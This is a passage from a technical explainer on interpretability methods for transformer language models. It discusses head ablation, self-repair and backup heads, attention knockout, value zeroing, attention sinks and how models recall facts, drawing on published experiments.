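Reciting 16 tokens exactly is a demanding test because one wrong token counts as failure. If each token independently had an 84% chance of being right, the model would complete only about 6% of the passages, which is close to the observed rate. A modest disturbance could therefore explain the result, even if the removed heads did not specialise in memory.

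The disturbance did affect memorised text more than other text. The top token's lead over the runner-up fell from 7.68 logits to 3.86 in memorised passages, and from 2.02 to 1.76 elsewhere. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because larger leads have more room to fall, but it does show that the model was using the 729 heads.

The format of the prompt can matter as much as the kind of text. Nam and colleagues fitted gates on the attention heads of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to preserve its ability to infer a word task from examples but destroy its ability to follow a written instruction for the same task. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth was converting between singular and plural, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with instructions. Tests that used only prompts with examples would have made the closed heads seem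 almost dispensable.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite a similar case in Llama-2-7B, where removing a single head made no difference on Wikipedia text but did on code from GitHub.

General measures can also hide the loss of a specific ability. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2 small's heads that had the smallest query weights. Perplexity on simple stories rose from 11.5 to 23.4, compared with 140 when heads were removed at random. But on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives an object, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. The choice of heads may have contributed to this drop, because query weights affect only where a head attends.

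Bansal and colleagues scored each head in OPT-66B on the two parts of an induction head's job, attending to the right token (routing) and copying whichever token it attended to (content). As they removed heads, starting with the least important, the model's total capacity for this kind of routing held up well until about 40% were gone, but its total capacity for copying fell steadily from the start. Many heads that contributed little to the 14 tasks could therefore still copy, and might do so on text that led them to attend to the right token.

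Pruning can also change how the remaining heads distribute their attention. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured how widely each head in GPT-2 XL spread its attention over memorised passages, using entropy, which is zero when all the attention goes to one token. The average per head rose from 1.27 before pruning to 3.53 afterwards. The 471 remaining heads must have spread their attention more widely than before, because their combined entropy was higher than that of all 1,200 heads before pruning, and entropy is never negative. Removing the heads with the most concentrated attention therefore can't explain the whole increase.

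Heads can attend to the wrong token even when none of them have been removed. In another experiment, Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the neurons in GPT-2 small's MLP layers and left every head in place. One head that normally helps copy the recipient's name gave 60% of its attention to the giver and 12% to the recipient. The model named the right person only 17.7% of the time, well below chance.

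## Why can removing an important head change little?

When an experimenter removes a head, every later layer runs on a residual stream that lacks the head's output, and some of those layers then produce different outputs. If these changes favour the right answer, they make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It is one reason a head can contribute to an answer and still look dispensable when removed.

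Suppose that zeroing the toy head, which adds 2.1 to the right answer's logit, lowers that logit by only 0.8. The drop is smaller than 2.1 because a later head that normally adds 0.2 now adds 1.0, and an MLP layer that normally subtracts 0.7 now subtracts only 0.2. These two changes restore 1.3 of the lost 2.1.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair in this way:

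self-repair = direct effect − total effect = 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3

The direct effect of removing a head is how far the logit would fall if all later components kept their original outputs. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is how far it falls when they recompute. If a head helps the right answer and the total effect is larger than the direct effect, later components did worse without the head, perhaps because they depended on its output. The difference between the two effects gives only the net change across later components, so repair in one place can hide damage in another.

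### Backup heads

The first known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives an object. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Three late heads, called name movers, attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

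Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three heads with their averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed any indication of which name was right. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

They then remeasured the direct effects of the remaining heads and found that new heads were supplying the answer. They called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mostly copied "John".

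In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) attribute the backup heads' response to a change in where those heads attend. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it.

Two other heads, called negative heads, attend to an earlier token that the model is about to predict again and lower its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", such a head suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair among later heads.

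Both kinds of head therefore compensate mainly through routing. The trigger for this change is less clear. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' signal that directly represents the name, most backup heads hardly responded, so some other part of that signal must control them.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* describes similar compensation when a whole attention layer is ablated. The experiments replaced each layer's output with its outputs on other prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts.

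For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though later layers also lost information they might need. In the clearest examples, one later attention layer contributed more to the answer while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Further up the model, MLP layers accounted for more of the response.

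Self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes activations, because it occurs in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, since it trains models to work with parts missing.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside such narrow tasks. They replaced the outputs of individual heads in several model families on up to a million tokens of general text, and studied the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. The models partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit.

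Part of the repair involves no later head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A head that supports the right answer often writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies whatever is left. If the size is S before ablation and S′ afterwards, and the replacement adds nothing to the logit, then

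change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, across many layers. They consider this figure rough, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Rescaling affects the logit difference less, because it multiplies only the right answer's lead. If the lead is 3, the same 2% adds just 0.06.

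Much of the remaining repair comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what the head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, the one that repaired the most often made up for 10% of one head's direct effect. When Rushing and Nanda checked Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

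### Finding backups by removing heads together

If a backup head is completely inactive in the intact model, removing it alone changes nothing, just as with an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that already lacks a chosen set of primary heads. The candidate's score is

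score = effect when the primary heads are missing − effect when they are present

A head's effect is defined here as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A backup head scores high because its effect grows from one condition to the other. A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name movers in GPT-2 small. In their version of the experiment, removing the three heads reduced the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

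The score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the method was not simply picking out heads that matter in any damaged model. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

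To check that the backup heads were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact model. This reduced the lead by another 0.57, about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution. Other components probably compensated for this second intervention too.

Gong and colleagues call this step freezing, but it fixes each head's whole output, not just its attention pattern. Their experiment therefore shows that the backup heads' responses matter, but not whether the heads respond by attending to different tokens or by carrying different information.

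### Is it really a repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components already oppose the removed component in the intact model, and that ablation only lifts this opposition. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that something new happens when a head is missing.

A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, so they varied a signal gradually. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons' activity from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer:

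contribution = constant + γλ

The contribution of a backup that switched on only after serious damage would stay flat and then rise, while that of a component that steadily opposed the signal would follow a straight line with a negative slope γ. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a straight line with a negative slope.

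On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation change the signal by an uncontrolled amount that varies between prompts, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in these experiments. The earlier figure of 30% may have been higher because removing a head shrinks the residual stream, which reversing a neuron's signal need not do. However, the main results come from a single true-or-false task and from components selected for their effect on words related to truth or falsehood.

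Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found opposition between whole layers without ablating anything (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026). In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. They also tried removing the earlier layer's contribution from the next layer's input, and the next layer then often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution. But this pattern was absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads, so it can't account for all self-repair.

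### Does attention move elsewhere?

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of rerouting in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the narrator recalls happy visits to Aunt Sally, then begins another sentence about her that breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues it with "Sally". Certain heads attend to the earlier "Sally" partly because its vector contains a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature only in those heads' attention-score computation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

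Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. Freezing stopped the other heads from attending to different tokens, but the information they carried from each token could still change. If the heads had compensated only through changes in that information, freezing their patterns would have made no difference, so they probably compensated at least partly by attending to different tokens. Kamath and colleagues suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts. They report this only as a side observation on one example, without exact counts, and leave further study to future work.

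### How to read a null result

If removing a head has little effect, several explanations are possible:

| What the head does | Direct effect | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of removing it with its backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the answer | Small | Small | No larger than removing the backups alone |
| Supplies the answer, but others can replace it | Large | Small | Large |
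| Supplies the answer, but later layers cancel it | Large | Small | Small |
| Informs later heads, but others can replace it | Small | Small | Large |

The small effect is accurate if later layers cancel the head's contribution even in the intact model, because the model then gains little from the head overall. It understates what the head normally does if another head takes over only after the removal. The model usually repairs only part of the loss, so Rushing and Nanda expect the most important heads to still stand out. The greater risk is that an experimenter wrongly includes or leaves out borderline heads.

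Removing heads together can reveal backups, but testing every combination is feasible only in small circuits. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, notes that a circuit with 13 connections has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 connections has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets. Sampling can miss important combinations. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Random sets of heads revealed no serious gaps, but a targeted search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

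Removing many heads can also damage the model in general. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from GPT-2 large reduced its benefit from repeated text by only 3.6%. Removing a connected group of 184 heads eliminated the benefit entirely, but it also raised the loss on natural text by 4.8. Removing similar numbers of random heads reduced the benefit by 20–24%. The group therefore contains heads that matter for repetition, but much of the damage may be unrelated to backups.

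**Holding later components fixed** prevents them from compensating, but also from using the head's output as they normally would. The result depends on which components the experimenter holds fixed. *HydraHead* (2026) fixes the outputs of all later attention layers but lets MLP layers recompute, so its "direct effect" can still include changes in the MLP layers. Fixing only the normalisation removes one source of apparent repair without blocking later heads. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, this raised the accuracy of their backup ranking from 94% to 98%.

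**Measuring direct effects** takes little compute and needs no ablation, but it misses heads that act through later heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, removing early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were close to zero. Comparing direct effects before and after an ablation is more informative. On the name-mover task, this comparison ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 97% of the time, compared with 94% for co-ablation. But Wang and colleagues had chosen those backups by their direct effects after the same ablation, so the test is biased towards this method.

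## How is attention between chosen tokens blocked?

Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to chosen others and otherwise leaves the heads running, whereas removing a head discards what it carries from every token. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, an experimenter can stop "by" from attending to "Beats Music" but still let it attend to "owned". If "Apple" then becomes much less probable, "by" probably gets useful information directly from the name.

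### Setting the mask

The experimenter chooses which tokens to stop from reading which others, and in which layers and heads. In each chosen head, the experimenter sets the mask entry mᵢⱼ for each such pair to minus infinity, which makes the pair's attention weight zero. Researchers call the link from a reading token to the token it reads an edge. Geva and colleagues, who proposed the method, block edges in every head of the chosen layers. Each reading token must still have at least one token it can read, because otherwise softmax would divide zero by zero.

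The blocked token stays in the prompt. It keeps its position, its vector still passes through every layer, and tokens outside the chosen set can still attend to it, so its information may reach the answer through one of them. Deleting the token would change all three at once.

Setting such a mask can require replacing the model's attention code, which may introduce errors. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, first ran 48 inputs through their replacement code with nothing blocked. The outputs matched those of the original code to within 0.00006 logits.

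If the model generates more than one token, each new token becomes a reading token and needs its own mask entries. Without them, the model could attend to the company's name again while generating the second token of its answer. Geva and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the next token, which may be just the first piece of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

### Layer windows

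Blocking an edge in a single layer may do little, because the same information can pass between the tokens in another layer. Geva and colleagues therefore block the same edges in a window of consecutive layers, which spans nine of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J. They centre the window on each layer in turn and record how far the probability of the right answer falls.

Blocking attention in a window of layers doesn't remove information the reading token took in at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, but point out that if removing an edge does serious damage, the edge matters whether or not information leaked. Leakage is therefore mainly a reason to distrust small effects.

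Geva and colleagues also tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows caused larger drops, but information from the words for the relation ("is owned by") nearly always reached the last token before information from the subject. The exception was the single-layer window in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation made no noticeable difference. They suggest that several layers process this information.

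Wider windows locate an effect less precisely. If the blocked attention mattered in only one layer, every nine-layer window containing that layer would show the drop, and the effect would look like a stage nine layers long. Khan and colleagues blocked the same edges in single layers, in four-layer windows and throughout the model, which allows a useful comparison. Their model, Laya, is a 28-layer encoder that chooses among options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token placed in front of them. Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often a version of Laya that they had trained further chose the option with the right name. They then stopped each marker from attending to its option's name.

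| Layers in which markers can't read names (numbered from 0) | Questions on which the model follows the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 12 to 15 | 56.6% |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| 16 only | 25.7% |
| 16 to 19 | 15.0% |
| 18 to 21 | 51.6% |
| All 28 | 3.8% |

Layer 16 alone accounts for 41 of the 51 percentage points by which blocking layers 14 to 17 lowers the rate, which can't be seen from the window's result alone. Some reading also happens in later layers, since blocking layers 18 to 21 lowers the rate by 15 points. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network. If they had tested only those layers, they would have concluded that these edges hardly mattered.

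A wide window can also hide opposite effects in different layers. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* blocks whole regions of a prompt in a sliding window of five layers. In one decoder-only model, blocking the worked examples in early layers made the right answer more probable, which suggests they supplied a competing signal. After roughly layer 13, blocking them made the right answer less probable. A single window over all these layers could have shown almost no effect. The result comes from one selected prompt, and the paper presents it as exploratory.

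### Where the blocked weight goes

Wahba and colleagues show that when the blocked weight passes to the remaining tokens, all their weights grow by the same factor. If the blocked tokens had a total weight of m, the new weight of any other token k is

aₖ′ = aₖ / (1 − m)

The subject token in the toy head has a weight of 0.4, so blocking it divides the other weights by 0.6. The start token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and the last token's from 0.1 to 0.17. The start token contributes nothing at any weight, so the head now adds 0.17 to the right answer's logit. If the subject's weight were set to zero without rescaling the others, the head would add 0.1.

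The difference is small here only because the start token is neutral. Suppose its effect if read alone were −2 instead of 0:

| | Start token's effect is 0 | Start token's effect is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Subject's weight set to zero, others unchanged | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Subject blocked, others rescaled | 0.17 | −1.5 |

In the second case, the knockout lowers the head's contribution by 2.6. Losing the subject accounts for 2.0, and the remaining 0.6 comes from the extra weight on the other tokens, mainly the start token. *SpargeAttention2* (2026), which speeds up attention by skipping tokens, likewise splits the resulting error into a dropped part and a renormalisation part.

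Another way to write the change is more revealing. Let μ(blocked) and μ(kept) be the average effects of the two groups of tokens, weighted by attention. Then

fall in the head's contribution = m × (μ(blocked) − μ(kept))

With the altered start token, this is 0.4 × (5 + 1.5) = 2.6. Knockout therefore measures how much the blocked tokens differ from those that take over their weight. If the two groups carry similar content, blocking has little effect, even when the blocked tokens supply most of the output. Suppose the subject consisted of two tokens, each with a weight of 0.2 and an effect of 5, and the start token were neutral again. Each would contribute 1.0, but blocking one would lower the output by only 0.73, because the other would receive part of its weight.

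*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measures how many tokens must remain readable in real models to keep the loss on an answer close to the original. It reports that rescaling the remaining weights can substantially reduce that number compared with leaving them unchanged. The size of the reduction depends on the model and on how large a loss one tolerates.

### Value zeroing and deleted cache entries

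*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced value zeroing, which avoids rescaling by replacing one token's value vector with zeros and leaving the attention pattern alone. In the toy head, this gives the middle row of the table above.

Value zeroing is usually paired with its own measure of influence. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) zeroes the value of each context token in turn and records the cosine distance between the target word's original and altered vectors. It then rescales the distances to sum to one, so a token's score is its share of the total influence in that context. A token can therefore score high even if zeroing it barely changes the target word's vector. The score also doesn't show whether the change affects the model's answer, which knockout studies usually measure directly.

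Value zeroing and knockout both stop a token's content from reaching a token that attends to it, and Geva and colleagues describe their blocking effect as the same. However, only knockout gives the other tokens more weight. Zeroing a token's value vector also blocks its content from every attending token in the head, because they all use the same value vectors, whereas each mask entry in knockout applies to only one attending token.

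An intervention that changes the output of the attention layers more can still change the model's final output less. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares blocking attention to the first token with zeroing that token's value, in models that control robots. Blocking changed the output of the attention layers more, on average, but changed the robot's final action less from all 15 starting states. The paper tested whether this was because the extra weight on other tokens replaces what the first token supplied, and found that it fell far short of doing so.

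A third way to hide a token is to delete its cached keys and values. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. Deleting one token's entries makes softmax run over the rest, so attention gives a later token the same result as it would under a mask. But tokens that the model processed before the deletion could already attend to the deleted token, and the deletion can't be limited to one later token. Developers mostly delete cache entries to save memory. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that many methods for doing so deliberately keep the sink tokens.

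### Why the first token is a special case

The start token contributes nothing to the toy head's output, so zeroing its value would have no effect. But blocking it would double the weights on the other two tokens and raise the head's contribution from 2.1 to 4.2. In a head that gives 95% of its attention to the first token, blocking that token would multiply the weights on all the other tokens by 20.

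Heads attend to a sink because softmax gives them no way to attend to nothing. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves this for a simple task. At one token, the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a head in a single-layer model gave an ordinary token sizeable weight where the output should be zero, the token's value would have to be close to zero to avoid an error. But a token has the same value for every position that attends to it, so the head couldn't then include that token's content in the average at the trigger. As the model's error shrinks, nearly all the weight at non-trigger positions must therefore go to the first token.

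For deeper models, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has such a sink at some position. The theorem also assumes that attention weights must sum to one. Ran-Milo shows that attention without this constraint can solve the task with no weight on the first token. The paper also notes that models with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output, don't show sinks, so blocking the first token may be less of a problem in those models.

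Some heads in large models behave much like the one in the proof. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Blocking attention to the first token would force this head to write something at positions where it normally adds almost nothing.

Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first token noticeably lowered the right answer's probability, whatever that token was. Since some prompts begin with the subject, this made subjects seem more important than they were. Blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, but only by up to 40% when the last token could still attend to the first one. Blocking the rest of the prompt in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered it by about 20%, but by under 5% when the first token was left unblocked. If the first token is part of the subject, however, leaving it unblocked may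 let some of the subject's information through, so the 40% could be an underestimate.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disable attention by letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token, the sink. This knocks out all other tokens, so no head can bring in information from the rest of the prompt. It should be milder than also blocking the first token, which would force every head to give its full weight to the last token. The toy head would then add 1.0 from that token instead of the usual 0.1. In the six models they tested, the first and last tokens already received 64% to 80% of the last token's attention on average.

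They applied the method to prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Disabling attention around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model worse at negation, while disabling it around layer 17 made it better. They concluded that some heads near layer 17 promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog". When they disabled attention from one layer through the last, the model ranked the right answer above a chosen wrong one on up to 67.8% of prompts, compared with 50.5% before. They picked the best starting layer using the same prompts, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

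Zhou and colleagues prefer this method to copying in activations from a prompt without "not", because the copied activations could push the model towards the wrong answer. Their method brings in nothing from another prompt, but it gives extra weight to the last token's own content, so it isn't purely a removal.

### Blocking edges in selected heads

Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in every head can show that the model's prediction depends on that attention, but not which heads are responsible. Blocking it in only a few heads is more specific, and makes it possible to separate one of a head's functions from the rest.

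Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, compared blocking attention between chosen tokens with removing whole heads. They studied induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and so could help a model learn from examples in its prompt. To find these heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. They then either replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with averages or blocked only this induction pattern in the same heads.

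One task was to label four letters "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. Each prompt included ten labelled examples and ended in a colon. For example, the block prevented the final colon from attending to the labels after earlier colons. The table shows the accuracy; guessing would give about 50%.

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
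| Remove the top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block only the induction pattern in those heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Remove as many random heads from the same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern did about four-fifths as much damage as removing the heads, so most of what these heads contribute to the task seems to depend on those edges. The share was smaller on some other tasks. In one version of a task where the model classified pairs of words from ten examples, removing the heads lowered performance by 30 percentage points, and blocking the pattern lowered it by 17.

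Surprisingly, blocking part of a head's attention in InternLM2-20B was worse than removing the head on every pattern task. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on their specific pattern. Renormalisation could also explain it, because a removed head writes a harmless average, while a blocked head still writes at full strength, using information from tokens it would normally mostly ignore. Setting the blocked weights to zero without rescaling the others would help distinguish the two explanations.

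Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, block a much smaller set of edges. Their prompts ask, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese person or a Caucasian American to speak on Feng Shui, or whether either would do. They measure how much more a model favours naming one of the two people when one has a cultural link to the topic than when neither does. In each of eight models, blocking attention from the linked identity to the topic in two or three heads reduced the effect of the cultural link by between 9.0% and 23.5%. The rest of the effect remained either because other heads also connect the identity to the topic or because the information takes another route.

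They also varied the strength of the edge instead of only switching it off:

output = blocked output + α × (normal output − blocked output)

An α of 0 is an ordinary knockout, 1 leaves the head unchanged, and larger values amplify the edge's effect. For the toy head, an α of 0.5 gives 1.13 and an α of 2 gives 4.03. In most of the models, the effect of the cultural link grew with α over much of the range, which is harder to explain as general damage than a single drop would be. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the effect fell sharply at an α of 3. When Floro and Benedetto applied the scaling while the instruction-tuned models generated answers, moderate amplification raised the share of cultural questions on which the models chose the linked person by 1 to 3 percentage points.

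Selecting heads works less well when many of them contribute to the same behavior. In Khan and colleagues' model, no single head changed the rate of following the name by more than 8.8 percentage points. On question types not used to select heads, the rate was 75.0%. Removing the 80 most important heads lowered it to 29.4%, but also cut accuracy on unaltered questions from 90.3% to 41.9%. Blocking the attention edges from markers to names in every head of layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate to 19.4% and left accuracy at 90.0%.

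### Controls

Most experiments begin by discarding prompts that the model gets wrong without intervention. Geva and colleagues kept about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each model, since recall of an answer can't be studied on prompts where the model fails to produce it. But accuracy on the remaining prompts starts at 100% and can only fall, so the knockout needs a comparison, because any disturbance that lowers accuracy will look like the loss of something useful.

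**Blocking other edges in the same layers** tests whether the effect is specific to the tokens originally blocked. Khan and colleagues stopped the markers from attending to the question, the other options or the text that the question was about. This changed the rate of following the name by no more than 5.9 points in any window, compared with 51 for the names. The control was demanding because the text and the question made up 38.5% and 14.9% of all tokens, while an option's own name and description together made up 2.5%.

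A control that blocks the same number of edges isn't enough if those edges carry little attention, because the effect of renormalisation depends on how much attention weight is blocked. Here the question received 27% of the markers' attention on average in the middle layers, while the markers' own names received about 12% even in the layers where they received the most. Blocking the question must therefore have redistributed a good deal of attention, but it had almost no effect.

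**Blocking attention from unrelated tokens in the same heads** provides a closer comparison. Floro and Benedetto blocked attention to the topic from the identity that had no link to it. In the four instruction-tuned models, this strengthened the effect of the cultural link by 5% to 6%, whereas blocking the linked identity weakened it. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce opposite effects.

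Blocking edges in **random heads** tests whether the choice of heads matters. Floro and Benedetto blocked the same edges in the same number of random heads from the same layers, 100 times for each instruction-tuned model. None of the 400 trials matched the effect of the chosen heads, and the average change was close to zero. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a random head might already give those edges almost no weight. Crosbie and Shutova removed their random heads entirely, which doesn't test whether blocking the same number of other tokens in the induction heads would have done similar damage.

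**Unaltered inputs** can reveal general damage, but they can also hide a real effect. With the original names in place, Khan and colleagues' model scored 90.3% normally, 90.0% when markers couldn't read names in layers 14 to 17, and 88.4% when they couldn't read descriptions. The model was using both sources, but they pointed to the same answer, so losing either one had little effect on its score. The effect on its answers became clear only when the names and descriptions disagreed. Blocking the names then made the model follow the descriptions, and blocking the descriptions made it follow the names more often.

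## What has blocking attention shown about factual recall?

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout to study how a language model recalls a fact, such as who owns Beats Music. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they blocked the last token of each prompt ("by" in "Beats Music is owned by") from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, which express the relation.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the right answer's probability the most, by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers. So the last token seems to take in what is being asked before it takes in information about the subject. The two drops also came at different layers when the last token could still attend to the first token.

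The information about the company comes mainly from the end of its name. When Geva and colleagues let the last token of the prompt attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the answer's probability usually did not fall much if that token was the subject's final one, and otherwise fell by 50% to 100%. The final token ("Music" here) is the only part of the name that can attend to all the others. A separate analysis used gradients to estimate how much each token's vector influences the answer at each layer. For this prompt, "owned" mattered only in the first few layers, while the company's name mattered until deep in the model.

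These results show that "by" needs to attend to "Music" in certain layers, but not what information it picks up there. It could be the word "Apple", a range of facts about Beats Music, or only the name "Beats Music", which later layers would then have to look up. Researchers needed further experiments to find out which.

### What the end of the name contains

Geva and colleagues projected a vector onto the vocabulary to see what it contains. A model normally multiplies only its final vectors by the matrix that produces logits, but the same multiplication works on a vector from a middle layer or on a single layer's update, and it ranks every token in the vocabulary. Researchers often call this the logit lens. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

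Geva and colleagues then measured the "attributes rate", the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. In GPT-2 XL, the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer has run, scored 4.1%. In the upper layers, the vector at the subject's last token scored close to 50%, far above the vectors at other positions. This measure is loose because each subject had over 1,000 matching tokens on average, many of which may not state a fact about it.

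To find the source of these words, the experimenters zeroed ten consecutive layers' updates to the subject's last token. Zeroing early MLP updates lowered the attributes rate in layer 40 by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention updates. For Beats Music, one of the strongest contributions from the MLP in layer 20 is a vector whose top tokens include "Technology", "Apple" and "iPod". "Apple" may therefore be partly present at "Music" before "by" attends to "Music".

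The 88% figure measures the loss of related words, not of correct answers. Some of that loss may come from the general damage of zeroing ten layers of updates.

### How the answer reaches the last token

Geva and colleagues next projected each attention layer's update at the last token of the prompt onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction when the top-ranked token matched the model's final answer. The table shows how often at least one attention layer extracted the answer, with and without knockout.

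| Tokens that the last token can't attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything except the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| The last token itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Everything except itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Blocking attention to the subject more than halved the rate, as expected if heads carry the answer from the subject's positions. But stopping the last token from attending to itself also caused a large drop, so part of the effect may come from disturbing attention in general. In GPT-2 XL, the rate was noticeably higher when the last token could attend to itself and the end of the subject than when it couldn't attend to the subject at all. Geva and colleagues take this as evidence that the critical information is at those two positions. The difference was smaller in GPT-J.

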